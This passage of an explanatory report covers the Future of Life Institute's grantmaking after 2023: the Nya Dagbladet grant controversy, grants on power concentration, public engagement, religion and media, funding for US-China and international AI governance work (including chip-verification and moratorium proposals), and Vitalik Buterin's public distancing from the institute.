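FLI said that it had rejected the proposal in November, before any journalist asked about it, and had paid nothing. It had at first classified the site as right of centre and critical of the establishment, and had noticed that few other Swedish newspapers opposed stationing nuclear weapons in the country. FLI said that the site played down its extremism, and that it had not taken accusations of extremism at face value because people now use such labels so loosely. It later checked further and found an endorsement of ethnopluralism, which it called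 "blatantly inconsistent" with its values.

The evidence that FLI rejected the foundation in November is FLI's own account. Its same-day answer to Expo is consistent with that account, but FLI did not publish the rejection message.

Tegmark's first public response, on the Effective Altruism Forum, made things worse. He complained about Expo's headline, pointed out that the Swedish government had itself given the site about $30,000 in 2021, and said FLI "makes no apologies" for engaging with people across the political spectrum. Critics replied that Swedish press subsidies are meant to be politically neutral, so receiving one does not show that a newspaper is respectable. They also noticed that he had condemned racism in general but not Nazism. On 16 January he added a paragraph condemning Nazism, and two days later FLI published its full statement, which said it "deeply" regretted that it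 might have shaken its supporters' confidence.

Critics also objected to FLI's description of the letter as a non-binding expression of intent. Tegmark had written that FLI had approved the grant, and his only condition was registration. FLI correctly told VICE that it had never sent a contract, but anyone reading the letter would have expected the money. The letter also had some practical effect, since it ended up in the foundation's registration file. FLI described the proposal only as a media project related to its goals, which left people wondering what the $100,000 would have paid for.

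Most awkwardly, Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written articles for *Nya Dagbladet*, which also linked to some episodes of his podcast. Tegmark had appeared on the podcast and recommended it. FLI denied any nepotism. It said that the site had never paid Shapiro, that the proposal included no money for him, and that the revelations had shocked him.

That addresses whether Shapiro would have profited, but critics had also asked whether he had put the two organisations in touch and whether Tegmark should have stepped aside from the decision. FLI did not address either point in its statement, and Tegmark had signed the letter himself. Nothing in the record suggests that Tegmark shared the site's views. More likely, a family link made an unfamiliar outlet seem safer than it was.

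FLI promised to ask for more information about an organisation, its staff and its history before moving a proposal forward, unless it already knew the organisation well or there was clearly nothing to object to, as with a major university. It also promised more internal review, and outside review "in appropriate cases". Earlier checks would probably have caught *Nya Dagbladet*, whose articles were public. But FLI did not say who decides which cases are appropriate, and it announced no new rule for applicants with personal ties to a director.

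## What did it fund after the 2023 pause letter?

In its open calls before the pause letter, FLI funded researchers almost exclusively. Afterwards it also funded people trying to change what others think or do about AI, including union organisers, journalists, clergy and campaigners.

FLI's grantmaking took time to change after the letter. It opened no new call in 2023 but kept making institutional grants. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Objectives Institute* (2023), posted in October, describes a $500,000 grant to the nonprofit research lab of that name. The money was for two projects, Moral Mirror and Talk to the City. Talk to the City uses language models to sort and summarise many people's views on a question. FLI approvingly mentioned the lab's "network of volunteer researchers from top AI labs", but it now asks its Buterin Fellows to acknowledge that working for most of the leading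 laboratories is a net negative for humanity.

From 2024, leaving aside fellowships, FLI opened five calls. The opening dates below come from the Future of Life Institute's *Archives*.

| Call | Opened | Money | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and the Sustainable Development Goals | February 2024 | $150,000 awarded | 10 |
| Global institutions to govern advanced AI | February 2024 | $90,000 awarded | 6 |
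| AI-driven concentration of power | June 2024 | up to $4 million | 13 |
| Engaging the public and stakeholder groups | December 2024 | up to $5 million | 14 |
| Religious projects on the AGI race | December 2025 | about $100,000 to $150,000 per request | at least 3 |

### Small grants for "problem-solving AI"

In July 2024 FLI announced 16 grants for "problem-solving AI", which went to the winners of the two calls from that February. Ten winners would write papers on how AI might affect the UN's Sustainable Development Goals on poverty, health, energy and climate. The other six would design global institutions to govern AGI. Each winner received $15,000, for a total of $240,000, according to the Future of Life Institute (2024).

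The two calls drew 130 entrants from 39 countries. More than 100 applied for the development grants, so fewer than one in ten of them won. The call on institutions had at most about 30 entrants for its six grants.

The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) explains the purpose of the development call. People had used the promise that AI would end poverty or cure disease "to justify a corporate race to develop ever more powerful systems", and FLI wanted to know how much capability these goals require. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures Program, said that people could already get most of AI's benefits by building systems for specific problems. This applies Tegmark's case for tool AI to poor countries. If narrower systems can deliver the benefits of AI, those benefits don't justify hurrying towards AGI.

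Seven of the ten winners worked in Africa, India or Colombia. Patrick Owoche of Kibabii University in Kenya and Nicholas Ngepah of the African Institute for Inclusive Growth in South Africa both wrote about maternal mortality. In India, Surekha Tetali of Mahindra University studied how AI could help people cope with extreme heat, and Reeta Sharma of The Energy and Resources Institute studied climate resilience. Andrés García-Suaza of the Universidad del Rosario in Colombia studied labour markets and poverty. Judging by their titles, none of the ten projects was mainly about energy, one of the four goals FLI had named.

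FLI has put most of the papers on its website and concluded that they reveal useful applications that few people notice or fund. That may well be right, but the argument about the race depends on whether a more general system would do better, and a $15,000 paper can describe a promising use of AI without being able to measure that.

### Concentration of power

FLI's next call, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, was far larger, offering up to $4 million. It described several ways AI could concentrate power. A government could use it for surveillance and propaganda until democracy collapsed. A few companies could become so dominant that entire industries depended on them. Or AI could amass power by itself and leave "no human in charge at all".

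This call reflected the same fear of AI taking over that lies behind FLI's objection to an AGI race, though it did not use the word "race". FLI was unlikely to fund anyone who dismissed the rapid growth in what AI can do or the need for advanced systems to be safe, and it ruled out projects that would probably hand power to AI systems themselves.

FLI was also sceptical of a popular remedy, open-source AI. It reasoned that the big technology companies had grown enormous even though open alternatives existed for most of their core products, so making AI more widely available was not enough. FLI preferred ideas such as AI that public bodies develop and control, assistants loyal to their users, and new ways to sue AI companies for abuses of power.

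Most of the money whose recipient is known went to a single project. The Future of Life Institute's grant page *OpenMined Foundation* (2025) records $1,661,750 for OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for using data without copying it. FLI had told applicants to expect $100,000 to $500,000. OpenMined received more than three times the upper figure, and over 40% of the maximum FLI had planned to spend.

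OpenMined's project is meant for publishers, research institutes and other organisations whose material AI companies use to train their models. The material stays on the owner's computers, which process a developer's query and send back an answer for a fee. Because the owner can refuse a query, it keeps some bargaining power that it would lose if a company had a copy of everything. The weakness is that AI companies have to take part, and many of them have already trained on material they did not pay for. OpenMined has committed to building a proof of concept, which would show that the software works but not that developers would pay to use it.

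The other known amounts are much smaller. The Institute for Security and Technology received $242,981, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Security and Technology*. With the Institute for Law & AI, it is writing guidance on when US agencies should weigh national security in an antitrust case against an AI company. A company facing such a case could argue that breaking it up would help China, and clear rules might make that defence harder to abuse. Formation Research received $80,300, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Formation Research* (2025), to estimate how likely AI is to lock in a power structure for a very long time.

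Four other projects were these:

- The Center for AI Safety would run its own call for research on safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. At present a user can remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further.
- Mila would simulate social media discussions, such as those before an election, to test defences against manipulation by AI.
- CalMatters and The Markup, two linked American newsrooms, would investigate who controls AI and track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions.
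- Another team would build an index of how far AI is helping to concentrate power under different kinds of government, including established democracies.

FLI also gave $315,975 to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the magazine that keeps the Doomsday Clock (Future of Life Institute, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2025). The magazine is one of the few grantees in this round with work to show. In October 2025, its newsletter *The AI Power Trip* (2025) announced a year-long series on how AI developers are gaining control over government, information, energy and the military, and credited FLI for its support. The newsletter also featured an article on experts' warnings that a new US visa fee would hurt American AI innovation, which FLI is unlikely to have commissioned.

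### Unions, parents and protesters

FLI's largest funding call, in December 2024, openly aimed to build a movement. *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* offered up to $5 million to educate and organise the public and particular groups within it. FLI argued that many lawmakers understood the danger of "an out-of-control race to develop increasingly powerful general-purpose AI" but did not believe that voters cared. The pause letter also used the phrase "out-of-control race".

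FLI said it wanted a future in which advanced AI systems benefit everyone "as tools, rather than as unpredictable and uncontrollable systems". It referred applicants to its position statement on AI so they could see whether they agreed. It strongly preferred proposals that used professional organisers, and gave large protests as an example of what it might fund. It promised to consider groups from across the political spectrum but warned that it would probably reject anything too partisan.

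The process was much like the one for nuclear research. The main difference was that applicants had to set measurable targets for engaging people. For longer projects, FLI would award only the first year's funding at the start, and later payments would depend on progress.

FLI chose 14 projects. If it kept to its $5 million ceiling, the average grant was at most about $357,000. Granted AI's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, a copy of the call in a grant directory, still lists several of the recipients.

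Three of the projects were about work. Blueprint for Free Speech, a group that defends whistleblowers, would mobilise trade unions in Germany and Greece, including IG Metall and Ver.di, against the misuse of AI. Another grant paid for using Talk to the City with labour unions, so the AI Objectives Institute had most likely won a second grant. With the third grant, the Catalyst Project would train students and workers in fields being disrupted by AI to build networks of organisers.

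Other projects had narrower audiences. The National Association of Voice Actors would hold a summit on AI and creative work, and the Young People's Alliance Education Fund would draw up a bipartisan, youth-led plan for AI. The project "Building Parent Power for AI Safety" would look into parents' concerns and press legislators and companies to act on them. The Institute for Security and Technology would also work with a group called AI and Faith on teaching material for religious communities, and the Engaged Buddhists for Responsible AI Initiative would find out which Buddhist groups might be interested in AI safety.

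Two grants were for work on institutions. The Economic Security Project would campaign in Sacramento, California's capital, against the dominance of large technology companies, and another recipient would set up an AI Corporate Accountability Hub.

PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, received $200,000. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) quotes the message the grant is meant to spread: "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe." This goes further than the six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter and is closer to the open-ended ban in the Statement on Superintelligence. A similar grant paid for work to raise awareness of the strategic risks of superhuman AI. The remaining two projects concerned an international moratorium and talks between the United States, China and the European Union.

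The programme's weak point is its claim to be grassroots. FLI argued that the public was already worried and that organisers would only make the worry visible. Polls do find a lot of unease about AI, but people can dislike AI without ranking it above rent or healthcare, and a wealthy funder that pays professionals to organise them may make their concern look stronger than it is. FLI requires measurable targets, but these help only if they measure more than attendance. For example, a union changing its bargaining demands would be better evidence of real concern than a well-attended webinar.

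### Religious projects on the AGI race

In December 2025 FLI issued a funding call that named the AGI race in its title. Technion's *Religious projects (including research) tackling the challenges posed by the AGI race* (2026), a notice for researchers at the Israeli university, describes two kinds of eligible work. Religious groups could try to "avert the risks from rapid AI development" or promote "pro-human visions of the future". FLI expected most applicants to ask for $100,000 to $150,000.

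The projects it chose focus more on pastoral care and family life than on competition between laboratories. According to the Future of Life Institute, one will produce media and monthly online sessions for Presbyterian and other Christian clergy in the United States, on subjects from child safety to existential questions. In another, scholars from the Ecumenical Patriarchate and the Serbian, Romanian, Bulgarian and Polish Orthodox churches will study how AI affects the human person, children and the family. The institute's summaries of these two projects do not mention AGI.

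A third grant supports Organized Intelligence, a Latter-day Saint conference on AI that FLI had already funded once. The earlier grant, of $174,000, went to the Utah charity Faith Matters, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026). The charity announced that the first gathering would bring scholars, technologists, artists and religious leaders to Salt Lake City on 4 and 5 November. The questions in Faith Matters' *Organized Intelligence* include how "unchecked AI development" might worsen social divisions or reduce human agency. That wording implies that AI development should be checked, so the conference did not start from a neutral position, but the announcement states FLI's support at the top.

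Religious groups are a sensible audience for FLI because they reach people who never read about AI policy and have long argued about what makes humans special. FLI also had reason to think the timing was right. In March 2026 it publicised a set of "pro-human" principles for AI that conservative, progressive and civil society groups had agreed on, and in May it published a guide to the Pope's first encyclical, which is about AI.

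### Grants without a competition

FLI continued to give money directly to organisations it chose. It often gave them "general support", which a recipient can spend on anything it does, although it had warned in the stakeholder call that requests for such support would probably fail.

The best-funded of these, among those with known amounts, is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a nonprofit that promotes research and tries to shape policy. FLI gave it $1.5 million in 2024, according to Kindora, and another $1.95 million in 2025, according to FLI's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026). Together the two grants total more than 14 times the whole "problem-solving AI" round.

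The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* describes five others from that year:

- Encode, a youth organisation that lobbies for "human-centered" AI, received general support.
- Tarbell, which trains and funds journalists who cover AI, received money for Tarbell Grants. These pay established reporters for original work on harms from AI, and are separate from Tarbell's fellowship for people entering the field.
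- The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded in 2007, received support for a project on "long-view leadership".
- Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, received support for research on the economics of AI that transforms society.
- A security-policy group received $1.5 million, the subject of the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus*.

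It is hard to tell how much Encode, Tarbell and The Elders each received. Kindora's copy of FLI's tax data shows a single payment of $2,470,096 to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for all three, plus nuclear war research and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works to give the public a say in how AI develops. FLI's own list for 2024 omits the Collective Intelligence Project, but FLI presents that list as a selection.

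Two of these grantees were also FLI's campaign partners. Encode worked with FLI on its Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, which FLI credits with helping SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. FLI and The Elders published an open letter urging world leaders to act on ungoverned AI, the climate crisis, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and nearly 4,000 people signed it. FLI therefore funds some of the independent voices supporting its proposals, though grants to campaign partners are an ordinary way to run a coalition.

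FLI's technical research grants from these years look small by comparison. Kindora lists $365,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for its work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. In 2024 FLI also joined a funding round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", devices built into or around AI chips that could check how people use the chips and enforce rules.

#### The institutional grants of 2025

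The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* describes eight grants, including the ones to the safe and ethical AI association and to Faith Matters. Another gave general support to CARMA, a research and advocacy group that aims to lower the risks from transformative AI. The Foresight Institute, whose worldbuilding work FLI had funded before, received money to expand its Existential Hope programme and involve more people outside the usual countries.

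The Talos Fellowship helps people start careers in European AI policy by giving them a job and support. FLI has long invested in European policy. Kindora lists two grants to The Future Society, one of $120,000 for advocacy around the EU's AI Act and one of $35,000 for advocacy on AI governance. FLI claims to have helped shape the Act, which came into force in August 2024. Talos may have a longer-lasting effect than either grant, because regulators will be interpreting the Act for years and will need staff who understand AI.

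FLI's description of the "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project fits the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank that promotes marriage. The project aims to steer AI development towards protecting families. FLI funded it alongside the Economic Security Project and the trade unions, which suggests that FLI was sincere in its promise to work across the political spectrum. These groups agree that AI companies need restraint, but they probably disagree about almost everything the state should do with the money or power it takes from those companies.

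### Paying for journalism and videos

FLI has put a good deal of money into media. One of its 2025 grants went to HITRECORD, a production company co-founded by the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who had signed the Statement on Superintelligence, to make digital content about AI safety, ethics and risks. In 2024 FLI also ran Superintelligence Imagined, a contest for creative works explaining the risks of superintelligence. It advertised the contest's five $10,000 prizes in *New $4 million grants program!*.

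FLI also runs the Digital Media Accelerator, a standing programme for people who make YouTube series, TikTok channels, podcasts or newsletters. Granted AI reports that FLI takes applications at any time and wants creators who will make AI safety a regular part of their output. The programme's suggested topics include progress towards AGI, loss of control and human extinction.

FLI has been more careful with professional newsrooms. It gave $487,000 for "Unmasking AI", an investigation of AI companies and their relationship with governments. FLI states in *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026) that it has no editorial control over the reporting. But it lists "influencing policy and regulatory changes in AI" among the project's goals, and it campaigns for such changes itself.

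Funders of journalism often work this way, and a newsroom that keeps control of its stories can still publish ones that embarrass its donor. But FLI can influence the choice of subject. The Bureau, the Bulletin, CalMatters, The Markup and Tarbell's reporters have FLI money to look for harm done by AI companies, and none of these grants pays for reporting on whether warnings about AI have been exaggerated. The Bulletin told its readers who was paying for its series, so they can take this into account, but viewers of a short video may not know who funded it.

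### The rest of the money for 2025

FLI's accounts show $26.7 million in grants for 2025, but its published lists clearly account for less than half of that. The two large calls that year total $9 million, though FLI is unlikely to have paid all of it in 2025 because some of the grants run for several years. Even counting the full $9 million, plus the $2.6 million for the association for safe and ethical AI, the Bureau and Faith Matters, about $15.1 million is not clearly accounted for.

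Some of the remainder went to CARMA, Foresight, HITRECORD, Talos and the family project. Even if each had received as much as the association, $5.4 million would be unaccounted for. The Buterin fellowships and the payments to video creators could explain part of it. FLI calls its eight institutional grants "some" of those it made in 2025, so there are probably others, perhaps including more money for Improve the News, which it had funded heavily before. Its tax return for the year should name the American recipients.

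### Since July 2026

FLI posted its 2025 institutional grants on 17 July 2026 and has added no new programme to its archive since. In late November, its *Grantmaking work* listed nothing as open, and the fellowships were closed. FLI may be between rounds, as it was for most of 2023.

The same page still has a passage from FLI's early years, in which it argued that the way to a safer future is "not to impede the development of this new technology" but to fund safety research. FLI's present position is close to the opposite, and PauseAI US would find the passage hard to agree with. A newer commitment to nonviolence bars FLI from funding anyone who engages in or incites violence, threats or harassment, and requires grantees to work "peacefully and lawfully". FLI had invited proposals for large protests, and under this rule a grantee can march outside an AI company's offices but cannot illegally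 block the entrance.

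## What did it fund on China and on international limits?

FLI has spent only a small part of its grant money on the kind of international agreement its leaders call for. In 2024 and 2025, about 3% went to work on relations between the United States and China, global institutions for AI or an international moratorium. Including its support for two international bodies with much broader aims raises the share to about 15%. Both figures are estimates, because FLI has not published all the amounts.

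### The US-China fellowships

In September 2024 FLI opened a PhD fellowship for research on how the United States and China could work together to reduce the risks of AI. It covers five years of tuition, a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for research costs, the same as FLI's technical PhD fellowship, according to FLI's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*. It is open to people planning a PhD on the subject, or already doing one without other funding for this work. FLI's pause in applications in autumn 2026 also covers this fellowship.

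The University of Vienna advertised the fellowship as the "Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in US-China AI governance collaboration", but FLI's page does not use Buterin's name. FLI has awarded five of these fellowships. It posted the first three on its website only on 19 January 2026, according to FLI's *People group*.

| Fellow | University | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Kayla Blomquist | Oxford | 2025 |
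| John Ferguson | Cambridge | 2025 |
| Ruofei Wang | Southern Denmark | 2025 |
| Oskar Galeev | Johns Hopkins | 2026 |
| Kristy Loke | King's College London | 2026 |

FLI does not list the fellows' research topics, but its priorities for the programme show what it wanted to fund. Fellows can study when rival powers cooperate on a dangerous technology. FLI cites research on nuclear safety, which found that contact between scientists strongly affected whether the United States shared safety technology with its rivals. Fellows can also compare how the United States and China manage the risks of AI, or work out which arrangement would suit them best, from informal norms to a treaty. FLI suggests studying what other countries could do, too.

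The priorities include research that could weaken FLI's case. According to one study FLI cites, arms control for military AI is unlikely because inspectors could not tell military systems from civilian ones. The priorities do not mention AGI or a cap on computing power, so someone could win a fellowship for work on ordinary technical standards. None of the five fellows is at a Chinese university, which limits how much the programme can do to connect researchers in the two countries.

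If all five fellows draw the full stipend and research money for five years, the cost will be $1.05 million. Tuition, assumed to average $30,000 a year per fellow, would bring it to $1.8 million.

### The call for designs of global institutions

In February 2024 FLI invited researchers to design an institution that could govern AGI worldwide. Jones (2024) announced this call in *Realising Aspirational Futures*, alongside the one on poverty, health, energy and climate. Applicants had to explain how their institution would keep the world stable if there were no AGI projects, one, or several, and they could propose a design that would work in all three cases.

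The Future of Life Institute's *Call for proposed designs for global institutions governing AI* uses "AGI" for a system that outperforms every human at a wide range of mental tasks. Most people, including Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder whose definition FLI borrowed, would call that superintelligence. FLI gave a reason to think about each case:

- **No AGI.** Following Aguirre, FLI argued that nobody should run an AGI until its makers can prove that it will not take control away from people or cause a catastrophe. This requires a way to catch cheats.
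- **One AGI.** Even a perfectly obedient AGI would give its operator so much power that other countries might try to destroy it. The great powers would therefore have to build it together, or put it under a global institution as soon as it existed.
- **Several AGIs.** Countries would have to maintain a balance of power and agree on how to share the benefits. FLI asked, for instance, whether Vanuatu should have the same voting weight as Japan.

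FLI did not require applicants to favour a ban. It asked those who wanted a joint project how they would persuade major states to give up so much sovereignty. It worried that people would assume trustworthy global governance was impossible unless someone explained clearly how it could work.

Outside experts reviewed the proposals, and each of the six winners received $15,000 for a paper due on 13 September 2024. The round cost $90,000, much less than the $224,747 that FLI gave The Anh Han in 2018 to study safety agreements between competing developers. Granted AI reproduces FLI's summaries of the winning proposals.

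| Winner | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Haydn Belfield, Cambridge | An international agency to monitor AI, and one shared facility for the largest training runs |
| Justin Bullock, University of Washington | A global agency run by governments and companies, led by the US, the EU and China |
| Joel Christoph, European University Institute | A UN body that enforces a moratorium until an international AGI project can begin |
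| Joshua Tan, Metagov and Oxford | A network of publicly funded laboratories that build several safe AGIs |
| José Villalobos Ruiz, Institute for Law & AI | A treaty banning misaligned AGI, meaning AGI whose goals conflict with people's |
| Katharina Zuegel, Forum on Information and Democracy | A certification scheme modelled on Fair Trade |

None of these proposals would ban AGI permanently. Villalobos Ruiz would ban only misaligned AGI, and Christoph's moratorium would end when a joint project was ready. Bullock wanted governments to subsidise AI projects and work more closely with the companies that run them. That differs greatly from FLI's current demand to halt the most dangerous work, so the reviewers clearly did not select for agreement with it.

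Kindora lists payments to only two of the six winners' organisations. Metagov and Legal Priorities, which is most likely the legal name of the Institute for Law & AI, each received $15,000. Three of the others are in Europe, so FLI's tax return does not have to name them. Bullock's university is American, so a direct payment should appear, but none is listed. FLI most likely paid him through its donor-advised fund, since the Future of Life Institute's *A Global AGI Agency* (2024) gives $15,000 as the "amount recommended".

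FLI has published at least four of the papers. By the time Villalobos Ruiz finished, his subject had changed from a ban to a framework convention on AI. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines this kind of agreement, in which countries first sign a treaty with loosely worded duties and later add protocols that spell them out. Governments dealt with climate change this way. Rivals can join a vague treaty more easily, but the limits come in the later protocols, which some countries may never sign.

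### How Belfield would check a limit

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, borrows from the control of nuclear technology. The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the NPT is the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. He would build the equivalents for AI around the chips that large training runs need:

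1. A developer tells its government before it starts a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP. Later it might need permission.
2. Every advanced chip has its own identity number in a registry, and officials audit chips at random to see whether they are where they should be.
3. Auditors send randomly chosen chips a cryptographic challenge, a puzzle the chip must answer within a set time. If it answers late, it may be busy with a training run that nobody declared.
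4. Inspectors visit data centres to check that nobody has tampered with the chips, and compare what they find with the centres' own reports.
5. An international agency checks that countries apply the rules. A country that it has not certified cannot import advanced chips.

The challenge in step 3 protects trade secrets because it shows the auditor only whether a chip is in use. It therefore cannot distinguish permitted work from forbidden work, so the auditor would need accurate usage reports. The auditor also could not challenge a smuggled chip that was missing from the registry.

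Belfield thinks chips are a better target for control than software because so few companies can make them. He counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of export-controlled nuclear-related good, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. He expects the largest training run of 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, which would be hard to hide. His plan depends on better AI continuing to require more computing power. He concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if developers found more efficient methods or could spread a training run over many sites.

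The import ban is a strong threat to a country that has to buy its chips abroad. FLI most wants to restrain the United States and China, but the ban would be a weaker threat to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and to China if its own chip industry catches up.

Belfield's plan also has a different purpose from Aguirre's. Aguirre would stop anyone from training a model with more than 10^27 FLOP. Belfield's threshold is a tenth of that, but crossing it would only bring closer scrutiny. His agency "would not seek to prevent frontier AI development but rather to promote it" safely.

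Belfield's final institution is a partnership of companies and governments, led by the United States and its allies, that would carry out the largest training runs. Agreements with adversaries would come in the last phase. He had originally proposed to FLI a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries share. The finished version looks a good deal like the "entente" of democracies that Tegmark attacked in the same year. Belfield argues that an allied project would be safer and less hostile than one run by a single country or by the big technology companies. Tegmark could reply that China would still see the project as a race.

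### How Christoph would enforce a moratorium

*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) comes closer to FLI's stance. It proposes a UN organisation that would ban all AGI development outside its own international project. Any country could join, and the major AI powers would have guaranteed seats on its executive council.

It would license large computing facilities and keep a registry of the sale and use of powerful chips. Software would look for unusual patterns of use. Inspectors would visit high-risk sites quarterly and others annually, with 30% of inspections unannounced. Outside auditors would rotate every two years to keep them from growing too close to the people they checked.

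Penalties would depend on the offence. Late paperwork would lead to a correction plan, and failing to report heavy use of computing power would lead to fines and a suspension of research. Anyone caught building AGI without permission, or deliberately evading the monitoring, would immediately lose access to computing power and might face prosecution. They could regain access only after 24 months of full compliance.

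The weakest part is Christoph's threshold for AGI development, which is a training run of more than 1,000 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 10^15 operations per second for a whole day, so the threshold is about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Belfield puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 200 times that amount, so by Christoph's measure OpenAI was already developing AGI by March 2023. His organisation would have to inspect a very large number of companies and universities, most of them doing nothing that FLI fears. He could raise the threshold without changing anything else, but he would need a better reason for the new number.

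Enforcement against a major power would also be difficult. Christoph would rely on the UN Security Council to act against states that refuse to comply, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. He expects the organisation to take five to seven years to become fully operational.

Before the international project could release an AGI, the system would have to obey emergency shutdown commands in every test and keep to its ethical limits in more than 99.99% of 10,000 scenarios, which means all of them. But if a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, or 0.03% here. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. Even those would provide little evidence about a system that behaved differently outside the laboratory,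 which is one of FLI's concerns.

FLI has also funded technical work on verification. In 2024 it helped fund work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are the same kind of mechanism as the on-chip features in Belfield's plan. FLI names the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the organiser of that funding round but does not say how much it contributed itself.

### The Elders and other international bodies

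The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the largest recipient in this group. It received $1.5 million in 2024, about a fifth of what FLI granted that year. FLI gave the money as general support, so the association might spend some of it on international agreements but does not have to.

The grant to The Elders also has a general aim, "long-view leadership". FLI says a long-view leader relies on scientific evidence, listens to the people affected and tries to resolve hard problems, not only manage them. But The Elders had already taken a position on AI that suits FLI. Belfield cites them among those who proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2023. FLI combined their grant with money for four other purposes, so its size is unknown.

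FLI's lists of institutional grants for 2024 and 2025 and Kindora's list show no grant to a regular dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists. The closest is the project on talks between the United States, China and the European Union, one of the 14 winners of FLI's call for public engagement. The lack of a listed grant is only weak evidence that FLI has not funded a scientists' dialogue, because FLI's lists are selections, and a grant to an organiser abroad or through the donor-advised fund could easily be missing from all of them. It would be surprising if FLI had funded none, since its fellowship priorities point to the value of contact between scientists.

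### What FLI does itself

FLI also campaigns for international rules directly. In its 2024 call, it described its method as policy advocacy at the UN, in the EU and in the United States. That July it reported more than 35 full-time staff in the US and Europe. FLI had written its own proposal for an international AI governance organisation before asking others for theirs, and it gave applicants its proposal as an example. The Global Governance hub it opened in 2026 continues this work.

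FLI's sister organizations abroad are Future of Life Europe and Future of Life Asia. Neither appears in Kindora's list of recipients for 2022 to 2024, but that list may not include foreign recipients. The two organizations' budgets are therefore unclear, as is how they divide the work with FLI.

The accounts do not list international work separately either. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says its own programmes cost $8.6 million in 2024, including $3.2 million for staff, $1.9 million for marketing and communication and $1.7 million for legal and professional fees. If a tenth of that total went to work on international rules, it would be more than nine times the cost of the six institutional designs. The grants alone may therefore understate FLI's interest in an international agreement.

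### Groups that campaign for a pause

FLI has funded at least one group that campaigns for a pause, PauseAI US. The group's $200,000 grant is more than twice the combined cost of the six designs for global institutions. The project on an international moratorium came from the same call for public engagement.

Neither Kindora's list for 2022 to 2024 nor the Future of Life Institute's list of institutional grants for 2025 includes an earlier grant to PauseAI or any other group known mainly for demanding a pause. FLI therefore seems to have started funding pause campaigners about two years after it published the pause letter, though a small grant to a group outside the United States could have been missed.

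### The share of FLI's grants

The years 2024 and 2025 are the best basis for an estimate. FLI's returns for 2022 and 2023 list no grants for work on China or international limits, and most of the money in those years went to Lightcone, the Future of Life Foundation and unnamed recipients. The records for 2024 are nearly complete. The 2024 grants in Kindora's list total $6,285,957, and FLI's audited figure is $7,262,618. Most of the difference of nearly $1 million probably went to foreign recipients.

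The estimate has two versions. The narrow one counts only grants whose stated subject is China, global institutions or an international moratorium. The broad one adds IASEAI and The Elders. Four assumptions fill the gaps:

- FLI paid for all six institutional designs in 2024.
- Each of the three fellows in the class of 2025 cost $80,000 that year, made up of the stipend, the research money and $30,000 in tuition.
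- The projects on a moratorium and on talks between the US, China and the EU each received $357,000, the most that an average winner of that call could have received, and FLI paid it all in 2025.
- The Elders received a fifth of the $2,470,096 payment that covered their project and four other purposes.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs for global institutions | $90,000 | | $90,000 |
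| US-China fellowships | | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Moratorium and US-China-EU talks | | $714,000 | $714,000 |
| **Narrow total** | **$90,000** | **$954,000** | **$1,044,000** |
| IASEAI | $1,500,000 | $1,950,000 | $3,450,000 |
| The Elders | $494,000 | | $494,000 |
| **Broad total** | **$2,084,000** | **$2,904,000** | **$4,988,000** |
| All FLI grants | $7,262,618 | $26,723,738 | $33,986,356 |
| Narrow share | 1.2% | 3.6% | 3.1% |
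| Broad share | 28.7% | 10.9% | 14.7% |

The narrow share would be higher if FLI's unnamed foreign grants or its chip hardware spending included more work on verification. Both shares would be higher if some of the 2025 money went to FLI's related organisations, because that money would not count as outside grants. If $10 million went to them, the narrow share would be 4.4% and the broad share 20.8%. IASEAI accounts for more than two-thirds of the broad total, so the broad share depends mostly on whether unrestricted support for an association that promotes safe AI counts as work on international limits.

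## Why did Buterin distance himself from the Institute?

Buterin thinks FLI has changed since he gave to it. In 2021 it had plans for several kinds of catastrophe, but by 2026 it was campaigning mainly on AI, and he believes well-funded campaigns can easily go wrong. He explained this in a long post on X on 13 March 2026, four days after FLI announced a partnership with the governor of Florida. FLI had also recently launched an $8 million advertising campaign.

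### The post

Buterin was responding to users of X who said his gift to FLI connected him to the "various policy actions that they take", according to U.Today's *Vitalik Buterin Unveils What He Did With 500 Trillion SHIB*. He wanted to set the record straight. Malwa reports that he had already raised his concerns with FLI privately several times.

Buterin said FLI made "an internal pivot" after 2021 and adopted cultural and political action as its primary method. He worried that such action, backed by large pools of money, would provoke a backlash and solve problems in a way that is "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intended that.

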